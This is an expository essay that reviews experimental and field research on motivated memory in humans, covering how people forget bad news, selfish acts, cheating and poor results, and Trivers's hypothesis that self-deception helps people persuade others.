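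The two explanations make different predictions about unhappy people. If people remember what they want to believe, unhappy people should still remember good news better, but if people remember what matches their mood, they should remember bad news better. So just before the recall test, Prati and Saucet showed one group scenes from *Schindler's List* and *American History X*, another group scenes from French comedies, and a third group neutral scenes. The films changed people's moods as intended, and the groups rated their feelings at 1.8, 7.6 and 5.4 respectively on a scale from 1 (clearly negative) to 9 (clearly positive).

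A film may change someone's feelings for only a few minutes, so Prati and Saucet also ran an online survey of 753 Americans. Participants took a shorter test and had to recall their feedback about ten days later. This time, the researchers compared people whose usual mood was above the middle of the sample with those below it.

| Group | Recalled good news correctly | Recalled bad news correctly |
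|---|---|---|
| Lyon, neutral film | 89% | 75% |
| Lyon, comedy | 82% | 71% |
| Lyon, distressing film | 88% | 78% |
| US, better mood | 72% | 65% |
| US, worse mood | 74% | 63% |

People remembered good news better than bad news in every group. Only 100 people watched the distressing films, so their 10-point gap could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the 11-point gap among the 384 Americans in a worse mood. People in a bad mood were also not significantly better at remembering bad news than people in a good mood, as they should have been if mood mattered much. Mood may matter in more extreme cases, since reviews of earlier research have found that clinically depressed people tend to remember negative information better than positive information.

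Guesswork is harder to rule out than mood. Suppose 30% of people forget their feedback, good or bad, and guess. If three quarters of them guess that it was good, about 93% of the people with good news will answer correctly, but only 78% of those with bad news. (For simplicity, this counts any answer on the right side as correct.) Prati and Saucet found a gap of about the same size, but nobody in this example forgets selectively. The people who guess are only overconfident, perhaps for some unrelated reason.

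Zimmermann's results on beliefs count against the idea that people forget good and bad news equally often. If they did, both kinds of news should have lost some of their influence after a month, but the good news kept its effect. Guesswork may still account for part of the gap in recall.

### Successes that never happened

In *Motivated false memory*, Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020) looked for a more extreme kind of error. They also gave people Raven matrices and told them how they had done on each one. Months later, they showed people puzzles, some of them new, and asked whether they had seen each one before and whether they had solved it.

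People were more likely to forget puzzles they had failed than puzzles they had solved. They also tended to remember successes that had never happened, claiming to have solved puzzles that they had failed or never seen.

The memory game predicts the first error. The other two can't occur in it, because the student can lose a memory but can't invent one.

Suppose she solves 50 puzzles out of 100 and forgets half of her failures. She then remembers 50 successes and 25 failures. If she knows that she did 100 puzzles, she can see that 25 are missing and may suspect what happened to them. But if she remembers the missing 25 failures as successes, she has a complete set of 100 results, sees nothing wrong, and thinks she solved 75. Even if she knows that she sometimes invents successes, she can't tell which ones, and each success she remembers has only a two-thirds chance of being real. So in a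 model that allows invention, both remembered successes and blanks become less convincing.

Saucet and Villeval (2019), in *Motivated memory in dictator games*, point out that people in this experiment saw the correct answer to each puzzle before they said whether they had solved it. This is a problem because someone who finds the answer obvious once she sees it may think she must have got it right, which would be a mistake about her ability more than about her past. Someone who wrongly thinks a new puzzle looks familiar, and who knows that she usually solves such puzzles, may also reasonably guess that she solved this one. The evidence that people forget failures is therefore stronger than the evidence that they invent successes because they want to.

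### Remembering how one treated other people

People can be as unsure of their character as they are of their ability. In papers from 2004 and 2011, Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people infer their character from what they remember doing. A woman who doesn't know how strong her willpower is, or how much she cares about others, can look back at whether she kept to her diet or gave money away. A good deed is then partly an investment in her future opinion of herself. Remembering a selfish act would lower that opinion, so she has the same sort of reason to forget it as the student has to forget a bad mark.

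Saucet and Villeval tested this with 620 people playing dictator games, in which one person divides some money and the other has no say. Each dictator made 12 choices between a generous option and a selfish one. In one game, she could keep 20 points and give 8, or keep 28 and give 6. She had to type in the amounts she chose, so she couldn't avoid seeing them. After solving mazes for eight minutes, she was asked to recall how much the other person had received each time. An answer within one point counted as correct.

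In a second condition, a computer chose between the options at random, so the dictator had nothing to be proud or ashamed of. In a third, dictators chose for themselves but received no reward for remembering correctly. In a fourth, they had to recall the amounts they had kept.

| Who chose, and what dictators had to recall | Correct after the generous option | Correct after the selfish option |
|---|---|---|
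| Dictator chose; recall amount given, with reward | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| Computer chose; recall amount given, with reward | 16.3% | 18.8% |
| Dictator chose; recall amount given, no reward | 25.3% | 24.1% |
| Dictator chose; recall amount kept, with reward | 42.4% | 28.3% |

In the first condition, dictators remembered their generous choices better than their selfish ones, and this difference disappeared when the computer chose. Mood does not easily explain this result, because a cheerful person should remember generous outcomes better whoever chose them (although she may find them less cheering if she had no choice). After selfish choices, dictators in the fourth condition also more often forgot how much they had kept. This addresses the objection that selfish people may not notice what others get, since they presumably notice what they get themselves.

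The first result is somewhat fragile because it depends on the statistical method. When Saucet and Villeval compared each dictator's average recall for the two kinds of choice, the difference was far from significant. It became significant, at about 8 points, in a regression that allowed for differences between games and between people. They also found that the more selfish half of the dictators remembered less than the other half (21% against 30%), even though the two halves did about equally well on a separate word-memory test.

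The third condition troubles me more. If people forget their selfish choices to protect their self-image, they should forget them most when forgetting loses them no money. Yet without a reward, they remembered selfish and generous choices about equally well. The reward created the gap by improving memory for generous choices only, whereas Zimmermann's larger reward narrowed the gap by improving memory for bad news. Saucet and Villeval explain this by saying that the money made people try harder, and that they put the extra effort into memories they liked. This would resemble Conlon's finding that many people choose to talk about their successes because they enjoy it. But a person who wanted the reward would have earned just as much by trying to recall a selfish choice.

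The generous choices may also have been more memorable because people tend to remember unusual decisions, and dictators chose the generous option only about 31% of the time. The computer condition doesn't rule this out, because the computer chose the two options almost equally often.

Saucet and Villeval found no convincing evidence that people remembered being more generous than they were. When dictators misremembered a selfish choice, they overestimated the gift 55% of the time, compared with 32% after a generous choice, but the difference was even larger when the computer chose. Guessing may explain this pattern, because selfish options gave the other person smaller amounts, and anyone who guesses a middling number will overestimate a small amount and underestimate a large one.

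### Falling short of one's own standards

In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) report five experiments with 3,190 participants in all. In four of them, people divided money with five strangers in turn. The researchers also asked them how much it was acceptable to keep, since a gift of 20% may embarrass one person and seem fair to another. After a test of numerical skills that took about five minutes, people had to recall what percentage they had given on average, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

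People who had given less than they thought fair remembered giving more than they had. The bias was about 0.5 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.3 in the third, where every percentage point of error reduced participants' bonus. People who had met their own standard remembered correctly on average, including those who had given very little because they thought that was fair.

This design also directly tests whether people are guessing what they gave. If people forget the amount and assume they did what they think is right, those who gave less than their own standard should remember giving more, and those who gave more than their standard should remember giving less. Carlson and colleagues found only the first bias. In the second experiment, roughly 70% of the errors among people who had given too little were in the direction of their standard, compared with about half among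 people who had given more than their standard, as expected by chance.

In the last pair of experiments, one group chose freely. Each person in a second group had to make the same five transfers as someone in the first, and everyone knew that the second group was not responsible for its transfers. People in the second group showed no significant bias overall. But those whose forced transfers fell short of their own standard still remembered giving more than they had, with a bias of 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 among people who had freely given too little.

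Carlson and colleagues then split these people by how responsible they said they felt. The 138 who felt no responsibility remembered accurately on average, while the 79 who felt some had a bias of 0.50, as expected if guilt drives the bias. However, the experimenters could not randomly assign people to feel guilty. Someone who says she is responsible after reading that she isn't may have read the instructions carelessly, and careless people may also remember the transfers less well.

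Carlson and colleagues' finding that people exaggerate their generosity is compatible with Saucet and Villeval's finding that they don't, because forgetting some gifts can raise the remembered average without changing the memory of any single gift. Suppose someone gives 50% twice and 10% three times, for an average of 26%. If she forgets two of the three small gifts, the ones she still remembers average 37%, so she exaggerates her generosity by 11 percentage points. Carlson and colleagues suggest something similar, and they found that people misremembered more when they had given different amounts to different strangers. In Saucet and Villeval's experiment, dictators had to recall each gift separately, so forgetting could not raise an average in this way.

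Some people do remember behaving badly. Saucet and Villeval describe a 2013 experiment by King King Li in which people decided whether to repay someone who had trusted them with money. Those who betrayed their partners remembered it just as well as others remembered repaying the trust. The victims had worse memories of what happened. The betrayers may have remembered because a simple choice between loyalty and betrayal is harder to misremember than a series of similar sums.

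### Forgetting that one cheated

Research on memory for dishonesty has replicated poorly. In a 2016 paper, Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino reported that people's memories of their unethical acts become less clear over time, an effect they called unethical amnesia. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, lists two attempts to repeat the work, both of which failed. In one of them, *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions*, Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018) found no loss of accuracy across three studies of imagined wrongdoing. They argue that the original paper confused how vivid a memory feels with how accurate it is.

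The data are also in question. According to Many Co-Authors, a project that records who collected and who has seen the data for Gino's co-authored papers, Gino helped collect the data for three of the nine studies in her paper with Kouchaki, and Kouchaki never had the raw data for those three. An older paper on motivated forgetting, by Lisa Shu, Gino and Max Bazerman, has more serious problems. In a May 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, Bazerman reported that a direct replication of one of its studies had failed and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. Both papers are therefore weak evidence that people forget their own dishonesty.

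Galeotti, Saucet and Villeval (2020) ran a better test in *Unethical amnesia responds more to instrumental than to hedonic motives*. Most of the 1,322 participants in their online experiment played a game in which it was easy to cheat. In each of 20 rounds, a player silently picked one of six squares, saw the numbers 1 to 6 appear in the squares, and reported the number in her square. Higher numbers earned more money, and nobody could check which square she had picked. An honest player should average about 3.5. Galeotti and colleagues classed people as dishonest if their reported numbers were too high to be plausibly due to luck.

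Three weeks later, players had to recall how often they had reported each number, with a reward for accuracy. Excluding 55 people who had reported a 6 every time, the dishonest players remembered their average as 0.29 lower than it had been, while the honest ones were almost exactly right. A control group who had no chance to cheat but saw similarly lopsided sets of numbers also remembered their average as 0.29 too low, so the dishonest players' error does not appear to come from motivated memory. An unusual set of numbers is harder to remember than an even one, and people's guesses drift towards the middle when they are unsure.

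A second group of players learned just before the memory test that they could give back some of their winnings at the end, and should if they had cheated. Forgetting now gave dishonest players an excuse to keep the money, and those in this group remembered their average as 0.54 lower than it was. Galeotti and colleagues ran a follow-up with another 1,005 people and a memory test on the same day, and again found that protecting one's self-image was not a strong enough reason to forget.

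The second group may have remembered their cheating and lied about it, because it would be awkward to admit to cheating and then keep the money. In Amelio and Zimmermann's view, all experiments on selective memory test two assumptions at once, that people want to believe something and that they can forget what contradicts it. When an experiment finds no bias, either assumption may have failed. If the second group did forget, comparing the two groups helps show which one failed. Both groups had played the same game and waited the same three weeks, so they should have been equally able to forget, and the first group probably had too little to gain from forgetting.

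## Selective memory outside the laboratory: managers, pupils and investors

A manager whose pay and reputation depend on her results has more reason to forget a bad one than someone playing a short online game, but also more reason to remember it, because she has a business to run. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied such managers at a chain of food and drink stores. Every quarter, the chain ranks its store managers on profits, sales growth, customer service and a superior's assessment. The median bonus is about 22% of base salary. Each manager receives the full ranking and discusses her results with a senior manager, so she can hardly avoid learning her rank.

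In late 2015, 239 managers predicted which fifth of the ranking they would finish in that quarter, and could win about $22 for being right. They also had to recall their exact rank in an earlier quarter, which they had learned roughly two months before, and earned $1.50 if they came within ten places. The researchers promised to keep the answers from the company.

### Were the managers overconfident?

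47% of the managers had predicted a better fifth than they achieved, and only 17% a worse one. Rational people can make the same errors, so this pattern doesn't by itself show overconfidence. Suppose 100 new managers, 20 of whom belong in each fifth, get an early hint about their ability. The hint is encouraging for all 20 managers in the top fifth and for 15 of the 20 in every other fifth. Each of the 80 encouraged managers then has a 25% chance of belonging in the top fifth and about a 19% chance of belonging in each of the others. If they have to name one fifth, all 80 should name the top one, although 60 of them will be wrong.

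Huffman and colleagues therefore compared the predictions with what the managers should have expected from their past ranks. Of the 77 managers with long enough records, 48% were more confident than their record justified and 21% were less confident. Managers with at least two years in the job predicted the right fifth 35% of the time, about as often as newer managers (36%).

Their memories were wrong in the same direction. Of the managers, 56% recalled a rank more than ten places too high, and 24% recalled one more than ten places too low. The average error was more than 30 places in their own favour. Managers who had done better generally remembered doing better, so they weren't simply making it up.

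Managers with a flattering memory were also about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the future. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 75 people, but Huffman and colleagues found a link in the expected direction in 41 of 42 versions of the analysis, and the link was statistically significant in 30.

### Ruling out simple forgetting and ordinary learning

The best managers remembered their ranks accurately, and those in the middle erred mostly upwards. If the managers had forgotten at random, the best would have remembered their ranks as too low, the worst would have remembered theirs as too high, and those in the middle would have erred equally in both directions. A bad result in the quarter in question made errors more likely even among managers who had done equally well in other quarters, which suggests that the pattern is not just due to weaker managers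 having worse memories. Memory was least biased for a part of the bonus that depended on a group of neighbouring stores, as one would expect if people mainly protect their opinion of themselves.

Ordinary learning could also explain the managers' overconfidence. A manager might start the job overconfident for good reasons, perhaps because previous employers praised her, and not yet have had time to find out the truth. To test this, Huffman and colleagues estimated a structural model, which specifies how a manager forms her beliefs and is fitted to the data. In the basic version, she is a perfect Bayesian who remembers all her past ranks. Two years of results would correct even quite extreme overconfidence in such a manager.

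They then added information that only the managers had, in whatever form best fitted their predictions. In a third version, they replaced this information with biased memory, based on the errors managers had made when recalling their ranks.

| What the model assumes | Managers more confident than the model predicts | Managers less confident than the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate memory | 45% | 26% |
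| Accurate memory and private information | 43% | 25% |
| Biased memory | 24% | 23% |

Private information explains almost none of the managers' overconfidence, but when the model includes biased memory, its remaining errors are evenly balanced. In this version, 40% of managers distort their memories and trust them completely, 31% distort them but allow for the distortion, and 29% remember accurately. I wouldn't put much weight on these percentages, because the researchers assigned each manager to whichever type best matched her prediction. Assigning them this way also makes the model fit better than it otherwise would. But even when the researchers treated all managers as the type that fitted worst, the biased-memory version fitted the data better than the other two.

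### Pupils and their maths grades

The managers took only one memory test, so it can't show how their memories changed over time. *Self-Confidence and Motivated Memory Loss* (Roy-Chowdhury, 2022) used a survey that followed 790 children in Baltimore from 1982. Interviewers asked the children what maths grade they had got on their last report card, and school records showed the real one. The report card was about a month old in the spring interviews and more than three months old in the autumn ones, which came after the summer holidays.

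The two middle grades, Good and Satisfactory, are the most informative, because a pupil can misremember them in either direction. Pupils recalled these grades correctly 76% of the time in spring but only 48% in autumn, and almost all the extra errors were flattering. Roy-Chowdhury attributes about two thirds of the autumn bias to memory loss after the first month. The rest may have arisen earlier, or pupils may never have read a report card they expected to be bad.

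Because the survey questioned the same pupils repeatedly, Roy-Chowdhury could compare each pupil with herself. A pupil was about 50 percentage points more likely to misremember the lowest grade than the highest, so the result isn't just due to weak pupils having poor memories. For any given real grade, a pupil was also 7 points more likely to remember an Excellent in autumn than in spring. This increase was about 11 points among pupils who had said they were smarter than most of their schoolmates, and 5 points among the rest. It was also 11 points among pupils whose favourite subject was maths, and 4 among the others.

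A structural model helps explain these differences by separately estimating how much pupils want a memory that boosts their confidence and how hard it is for them to misremember. The longer delay made it about half as hard to misremember a grade by one step, but didn't change how much pupils wanted a confidence-boosting memory. Liking maths increased this desire by about 60%, but didn't make misremembering any easier.

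### Protecting confidence or confirming a belief?

Confident pupils might forget bad grades simply because the grades contradict what they already believe. In Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag's model of confirmation bias, people tend to misread evidence against their current view, whether or not that view is flattering. A pupil who thinks she is bad at maths should then misremember her good grades as bad ones. The Bénabou–Tirole memory game gives her no such reason to prefer bad news. In Roy-Chowdhury's reading, the game also predicts that confident pupils will distort their memories most, because they have more confidence to lose.

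The memory game fits the evidence better than confirmation bias alone. Even pupils with a low opinion of their ability tended to favour memories that raised their confidence, though only about a third as strongly as other pupils. Confirmation bias alone would have made them favour memories that lowered it. Both motivated memory and confirmation bias could still be at work, since they would have opposite effects in these pupils and partly cancel out, which could explain the weaker tendency.

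Nobody paid the pupils for accuracy, so some may have lied to the interviewer out of embarrassment. Roy-Chowdhury replies that the bias was much greater in autumn, when the pupils had no obvious extra reason to lie. Their confidence also rose with the grades they remembered, but their real grades made no detectable difference to it. This suggests that the pupils believed what they said, but not that their memories made them confident, since a confident pupil who has forgotten her grade may assume it was good.

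### Investors and their losses

Gödker, Jiao and Smeets (2024), in *Investor Memory*, used controlled experiments to study a decision people often make outside the laboratory, whether to keep an investment. In their first experiment, 229 people chose between a bond and a stock that was equally likely to be good or bad. A good stock gained 60% of the time and a bad one 40%. Everyone saw 12 of the stock's results, and most then had to recall them, either immediately or a week later.

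After a week, people who had chosen the stock remembered an average of 0.9 more gains and 0.7 fewer losses than they had seen. When tested immediately, they were wrong by only about 0.3 in each case.

Errors this small can change an investor's decision. Suppose she sees five gains and seven losses. By Bayes' rule, the chance that her stock is good is 31%. If she remembers one loss as a gain and trusts her memory, she puts the chance at 50%, and if she does this with two losses, at 69%. She can now keep the stock for another 12 rounds or switch to a bond that pays €5.10 a round. Given the results she actually saw, the stock is worth €4.38 a round, but with two mistakes in her memory she values it at €5.62 and keeps it. On average, she earns about €8.60 less than she would have with the bond.

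In the experiment, 41.9% of the investors who decided after a week reinvested in the stock when the bond was the better bet, compared with 20.5% of those who decided at once. People who remembered too many gains were also more likely to make this mistake.

In another of the experiments, 487 people bet up to 100 points that they had picked the better of two stocks. Those whose results suggested a bad choice bet 46 points on average when they relied on week-old memories, but only 32 when the researchers showed them the results again. Ordinary forgetting could explain some of this, since people who don't remember how their stock did will bet more than people who can see that it did badly. Forgetting should also make people who chose well bet less, but overall, people relying on memory bet about 9 points more than those who saw the results again.

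The evidence that these investors had a motive is weaker. Gödker and colleagues ran an experiment in which some people chose their stock and others got one at random. After a week, those who had chosen remembered 0.36 too many gains on average, a statistically significant error. The others remembered 0.18 too many, which was not significant. The researchers conclude that people mainly distort the results of their own choices. But the week's delay raised the number of remembered gains by 0.48 in the first group and 0.49 in the second. If delay has the same effect on people who have no choice to defend, protecting self-image can't be the whole reason.

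Raising the reward for accurate recall from 8 to 50 pounds or dollars gave slightly better support, because it reduced the bias among people who scored high on a self-deception questionnaire but not among those who scored low.

Investors make similar errors. *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (Fernbach and Walters, 2021) reports three studies of about 900 investors in total. In two of them, investors recalled their most important recent trades and then looked up the actual returns. They remembered the returns as higher than they were, and those who exaggerated most were more overconfident and traded more often. They also selectively forgot some trades, which was separately linked to overconfidence.

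However, a wish to protect one's self-image can't easily explain how these memories change with the market. In *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed a large sample of Chinese investors and matched their answers to records of their trades. Investors recalled their past experiences more positively when the market was rising. When it falls, according to VoxChina's *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs*, bad memories dominate and investors become pessimistic. That is when someone protecting her self-image would most need good memories, so the pattern looks more like the tendency to remember situations that resemble the present one.

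### What the bias cost

| | Store managers | Baltimore pupils | Investors in the first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was at stake | Bonus and standing at work | Grades and self-confidence | Possible winnings of up to €240, if drawn for payment |
| Delay before recall | About two months | About one month, or more than three | None, or one week |
| Reward for accurate recall | $1.50 | None | €12 per correct answer, if drawn for payment |
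| Measured cost of the bias | No worse overall performance | Not measured | More bad reinvestments |

Higher stakes don't eliminate the bias, but the settings differ too much to tell whether raising the stakes reduces it. Investors showed a bias after only a week, but they had to remember a dozen brief results, while a manager had to remember one rank that she had discussed with her boss.

The bias was clearly harmful only in the investment experiment. Overconfident managers performed about as well as others in the next two quarters. They tended to have higher profits but lower customer service scores, perhaps partly because they hired fewer assistant managers. Confidence may have helped them work harder and made up for some bad decisions, as can happen in the memory game. An investor can't make her stock rise by working harder, so a false memory can't improve her results, even if it pleases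 her.

The comparison doesn't prove that the managers' overconfidence was harmless. Managers with weak willpower may most need to deceive themselves. If so, they might have done worse without their overconfidence, and comparing them with other managers would hide that benefit. The comparison could also hide a cost if capable managers tend to be more overconfident.

### Motives that field data can't separate

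Field data can't rule out that people who have forgotten a result guess it from how well they think they usually do. Suppose a manager came 125th, has forgotten it and thinks she usually comes about 75th. She guesses 75th and appears to have a flattering memory. A manager who usually comes tenth guesses tenth and appears to remember accurately. Such guessing would produce accurate recall at the top, flattering errors in the middle and a link between memory and overconfidence, even if nobody forgot bad results more easily than good ones. The data on pupils are some evidence against this explanation, because even pupils who thought they were average or worse tended to remember their grades as better than they were. But only experiments that assign good and bad news at random can hold people's ability constant while varying the news they might forget.

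Even if the managers' forgetting was motivated, we don't know whether they wanted to feel good or to keep themselves working. Huffman and colleagues didn't try to separate these motives in their structural model. The bonus scheme is consistent with both, because managers can take pride in a good rank, and those who think they can reach the top, where the rewards are largest, have more reason to work. A company could try Bénabou and Tirole's test by paying some managers a fixed bonus for reaching a modest target. If the motive is to keep working, the most capable of these managers should start playing down their past successes.

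## Believing one's own lies to persuade others: Trivers's hypothesis and its tests

A store manager's ranking depends partly on what her superior thinks of her. If she believes she is good at her job, she may convince him more easily, so the belief can help her even if it neither pleases her nor makes her work harder. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers hypothesized that gains of this kind explain self-deception, and that people come to believe their own lies because they then tell them more convincingly.

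Trivers stated the idea in one sentence of his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals often gain by deceiving each other, natural selection should make them good at spotting deceit. That should in turn favour some self-deception, because an animal that is not conscious of the truth can't reveal it through "the subtle signs of self-knowledge".

Trivers and his colleagues ran their first experiments four decades later. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* gives several reasons for the delay. Trivers was a theorist, few psychologists knew his idea, and most thought that self-esteem or motivation was enough to explain why people overrate themselves. The article also gives the evolutionary case against both explanations. Feeling good does not by itself help anyone survive or reproduce, and if people needed more motivation, evolution could have made them more motivated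 without distorting their beliefs.

One could turn this argument against Trivers and ask why evolution didn't simply make people better liars. But as people got better at lying, others would get better at detecting lies, so no liar could stay far ahead for long. Other people have an interest in detecting a person's lies, but they don't have the same interest in keeping her unmotivated.

### What a believer gains

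Trivers developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011), where they describe four ways a false belief can help a deceiver. Suppose the student is bad at maths but applies for a job as a maths tutor and tells the interviewer that she is good at maths.

If she knows this is false, she has to think hard about what she says. According to Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, this effort is the main source of the signs that give liars away. Liars control themselves too tightly, so they blink, fidget and gesture less. They also pause longer and speak in a higher voice. If she believes what she says, the interviewer has no such signs to notice.

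She also saves effort, since she no longer has to keep two versions of her school record in mind. If the employer later finds out her real marks, he may forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie.

The remaining gain comes from overconfidence rather than from any particular lie. Someone who overrates herself shows more confidence than she has reason to, and von Hippel and Trivers argue that this brings many social advantages.

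A well-rehearsed lie needs little thought, so believing it should make less difference to how convincing the speaker is. Self-deception should help most when an interviewer asks questions the speaker didn't expect.

### How one mind could keep the truth

Von Hippel and Trivers also have to explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. They propose that the mind holds some information outside conscious awareness. Memories and attitudes can be conscious or unconscious, and some mental processes run automatically while others need deliberate control.

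The student might fail to recall her bad marks when the interviewer asks about them, yet feel uneasy in the room where she got them. She might say she likes maths, yet pair it more quickly with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones in a reaction-time test. Or she might look away from a list of old marks before she has decided whether to read it.

Keeping the truth somewhere in her mind may be useful, though losing it altogether would be simpler. If some part of her mind steers her away from teaching calculus, she can convince the interviewer without later embarrassing herself in front of a pupil. She may also need to recall the truth after the interview.

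The psychologists Hui Jing Lu and Lei Chang took up this possibility and argued that people should deceive themselves more when they are more likely to be found out, which depends on the status of the person they are deceiving and on how many people are watching. In a 2014 paper, they reported that people deceived themselves more when trying to deceive someone of higher status than when trying to deceive an equal. Their evidence was that participants temporarily had more trouble remembering the information they were hiding. This suggests that a motive to deceive can change what people remember, but it doesn't show that forgetting makes them more convincing.

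A hidden truth could also show in bodily reactions, as Gur and Sackeim thought it did in people's skin responses to their own voices. If an interviewer could detect such reactions, keeping the truth out of the student's conscious mind would not be enough to protect her.

### When a false belief pays

The argument comes down to a comparison between lying knowingly and believing the lie. Let V be what the job is worth to the student. If she lies knowingly, the interviewer sees through her with probability d, and she then loses the job and suffers a punishment F. Lying also takes mental effort m. On average she gets

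(1 − d)V − dF − m

If she believes what she says, the interviewer finds out with a lower probability s (perhaps from her old school), and the punishment is a milder G. But she also acts on the false belief in the rest of her life, which costs her C. On average she gets

(1 − s)V − sG − C

Believing the lie is therefore better than telling it knowingly when

(d − s)V + (dF − sG) + m > C

The left-hand side contains the first three claimed gains: she shows fewer signs of lying, risks a milder punishment, and saves mental effort.

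An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the interviewer. The job is worth 100 points to the candidate. The punishment is 50 points for a lie and 20 for a sincere mistake, and the effort of lying takes away 2. Even if the candidate is sincere, the interviewer finds out the truth 5% of the time. Acting on the false belief loses her 15 points. If she admits that she is bad at maths, she has a small chance of the job, and that chance is worth 30 points.

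| Chance that the interviewer sees through a knowing lie | Gain from believing it, before the cost C | Payoff from lying knowingly | Payoff from believing the lie | Payoff from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 90.5 | 79 | 30 |
| 10% | 11 | 83 | 79 | 30 |
| 20% | 26 | 68 | 79 | 30 |
| 50% | 71 | 23 | 79 | 30 |

Once the interviewer can see through more than about 13% of knowing lies, the student does better if she believes her own lies. If she couldn't deceive herself, she would start telling the truth when he could see through about 45% of knowing lies. Because she can deceive herself, better lie detection leads her to believe her lies instead of telling the truth.

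The harm the belief does her matters just as much. If thinking she was good at maths led her to stop revising and fail her own exams, C might be 70 instead of 15. Believing the lie would then be worth only 24 points, and she would do best to admit the truth when facing a very good lie detector. The belief does the least harm when she can keep it from affecting her other decisions, so it matters whether some part of her mind still has the truth.

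### When listeners discount confidence

So far the interviewer has either believed the student or not, but her confidence can also raise his opinion of her by degrees. Suppose she gains half a point for every percentage point by which he overrates her chance of being a good tutor. Overrating herself by e percentage points leads her to make bad decisions elsewhere, which lose her e²/40 points.

If he takes her confidence at face value, she does best to overrate herself by 10 percentage points, which gains her 5 points and loses her 2.5. As in the exam-betting example, the first bit of overconfidence does her almost no harm.

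Now suppose interviewers learn that applicants overrate themselves by 10 percentage points, and subtract 10 from whatever confidence they see.

| | Interviewers take confidence at face value | Interviewers subtract 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant is accurate about herself | 0 | −5 |
| Applicant overrates herself by 10 | +2.5 | −2.5 |

An overconfident applicant no longer fools anyone, but she would do worse by becoming realistic, because interviewers would then underrate her by 10 points. Every applicant is 2.5 points worse off than if all of them had been accurate and interviewers had trusted them. The student's two selves can get stuck in denial in a similar way, except that here strangers keep one another overconfident.

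Interviewers can weaken the motive only by responding less to differences in confidence. If an extra percentage point of confidence raises their estimate by only 0.2 points, the best amount of overconfidence falls from 10 to 2. If they ignore confidence altogether, it falls to zero. But confidence is useful information, since people who are good at something are usually more confident in it. Ignoring it matters less when interviewers have better evidence, such as a maths test.

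(Overconfidence might also pay without persuading anyone, if it leads people to compete for prizes they would otherwise leave to others.)

### The objections

If people are bad at spotting lies, a liar has little need to believe what she says. In laboratory studies, people generally spot lies only slightly better than chance. Suppose an interviewer doubts 54% of lies and 46% of sincere statements. Believing her own lie then raises the student's chance of getting the job by only 8 percentage points, worth 8 points to her. Leaving aside punishment and effort, that gain would outweigh a loss of 5 points but not one of 15.

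*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017) suggests that such studies may understate how well people detect lies outside the laboratory, where we want to deceive spouses, professional recruiters and loan officers, among others. A spouse knows how we normally behave, and a recruiter can ask further questions. Researchers usually tell people in these studies to lie, so the poor detection rates can't be explained by deceivers believing what they say. These rates do not refute Trivers, but they suggest that the gain from avoiding signs of lying may be small when strangers meet briefly.

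Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. An employer will eventually see how the student teaches and trust her less. The numbers in the example cover a single interview, so they make self-deception look more useful than it would be over a long working relationship.

Von Hippel and colleagues followed 894 Australian schoolboys for two years and found that boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular. Overrating their intelligence did not predict a rise in popularity, perhaps because the boys cared less about who was clever, but the researchers offered this plausible explanation after seeing the results. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better mental health or performance, which is some evidence against the idea that people deceive themselves to feel good or to work harder. The link between athletic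 overconfidence and popularity is only a correlation, though, and some other attractive quality may have made boys both more popular and more pleased with themselves.

Mercier also objects to the word self-deception, because no part of a person deliberately fools another part. Other critics of the 2011 article argued that a biased belief is not self-deception unless the person also holds an accurate one. Mele had the same dispute with Gur and Sackeim. The dispute has limited bearing on Trivers's hypothesis, because a person who believes something false shows no signs of lying, whether or not she also holds the accurate belief.

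Someone who never collects her marked calculus test is as sincere as someone who has forgotten the mark, and can be just as convincing. But she is at a disadvantage when she has to teach calculus, because she has no hidden memory of the mark to fall back on. She is closer to Carrillo and Mariotti's consumer, who chooses not to learn about a risk, than to a person who hides what she already knows. Several of the experiments that support Trivers involve this kind of strategic ignorance.

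### Essays about a stranger

Trivers's hypothesis requires that a wish to persuade changes what people believe, and that the changed belief makes them more persuasive. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) tested for both effects in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*. They asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark, with a bonus that depended on how effective the speech was. Some had to make him seem likable, some had to make him seem unlikable, and the rest could convey whatever impression they formed.

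Participants watched short videos to learn about Mark and could stop after any of them. Some first saw him recycle and return a wallet, and later saw him catcall and punch a friend. Others saw his bad behaviour first.

People who had to make Mark seem likable stopped watching sooner if the good videos came first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their essays more convincing. People who had to make him seem unlikable did the reverse.

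The experiment gives good evidence that wanting to persuade affects when people stop looking for information, and so what they believe. The evidence that the belief itself persuaded readers is weaker. People who had watched mostly good videos had good deeds fresh in mind to write about, and a writer who didn't believe the case might have been as persuasive with the same material. Stopping early was also a form of strategic ignorance, since those who did so never saw Mark's worst behavior.

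### Job interviews

Schwardmann and van der Weele designed a more direct test. They gave 288 people in Munich 15 Raven matrices, the same kind of intelligence test that Zimmermann used, and put them into groups of four. Half then learned that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face meetings that they had come in the top two of their group. The other half, who would play the employers, had not yet been told about this.

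Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four, with a €3 prize to encourage accuracy. The average should have been 50%, since half of each group is in the top two. It was 57.8% among people who knew nothing about the interviews and 62.0% among those who expected to be interviewed. The prospect of persuading someone therefore increased average overconfidence by about half, from 7.8 percentage points to 12.

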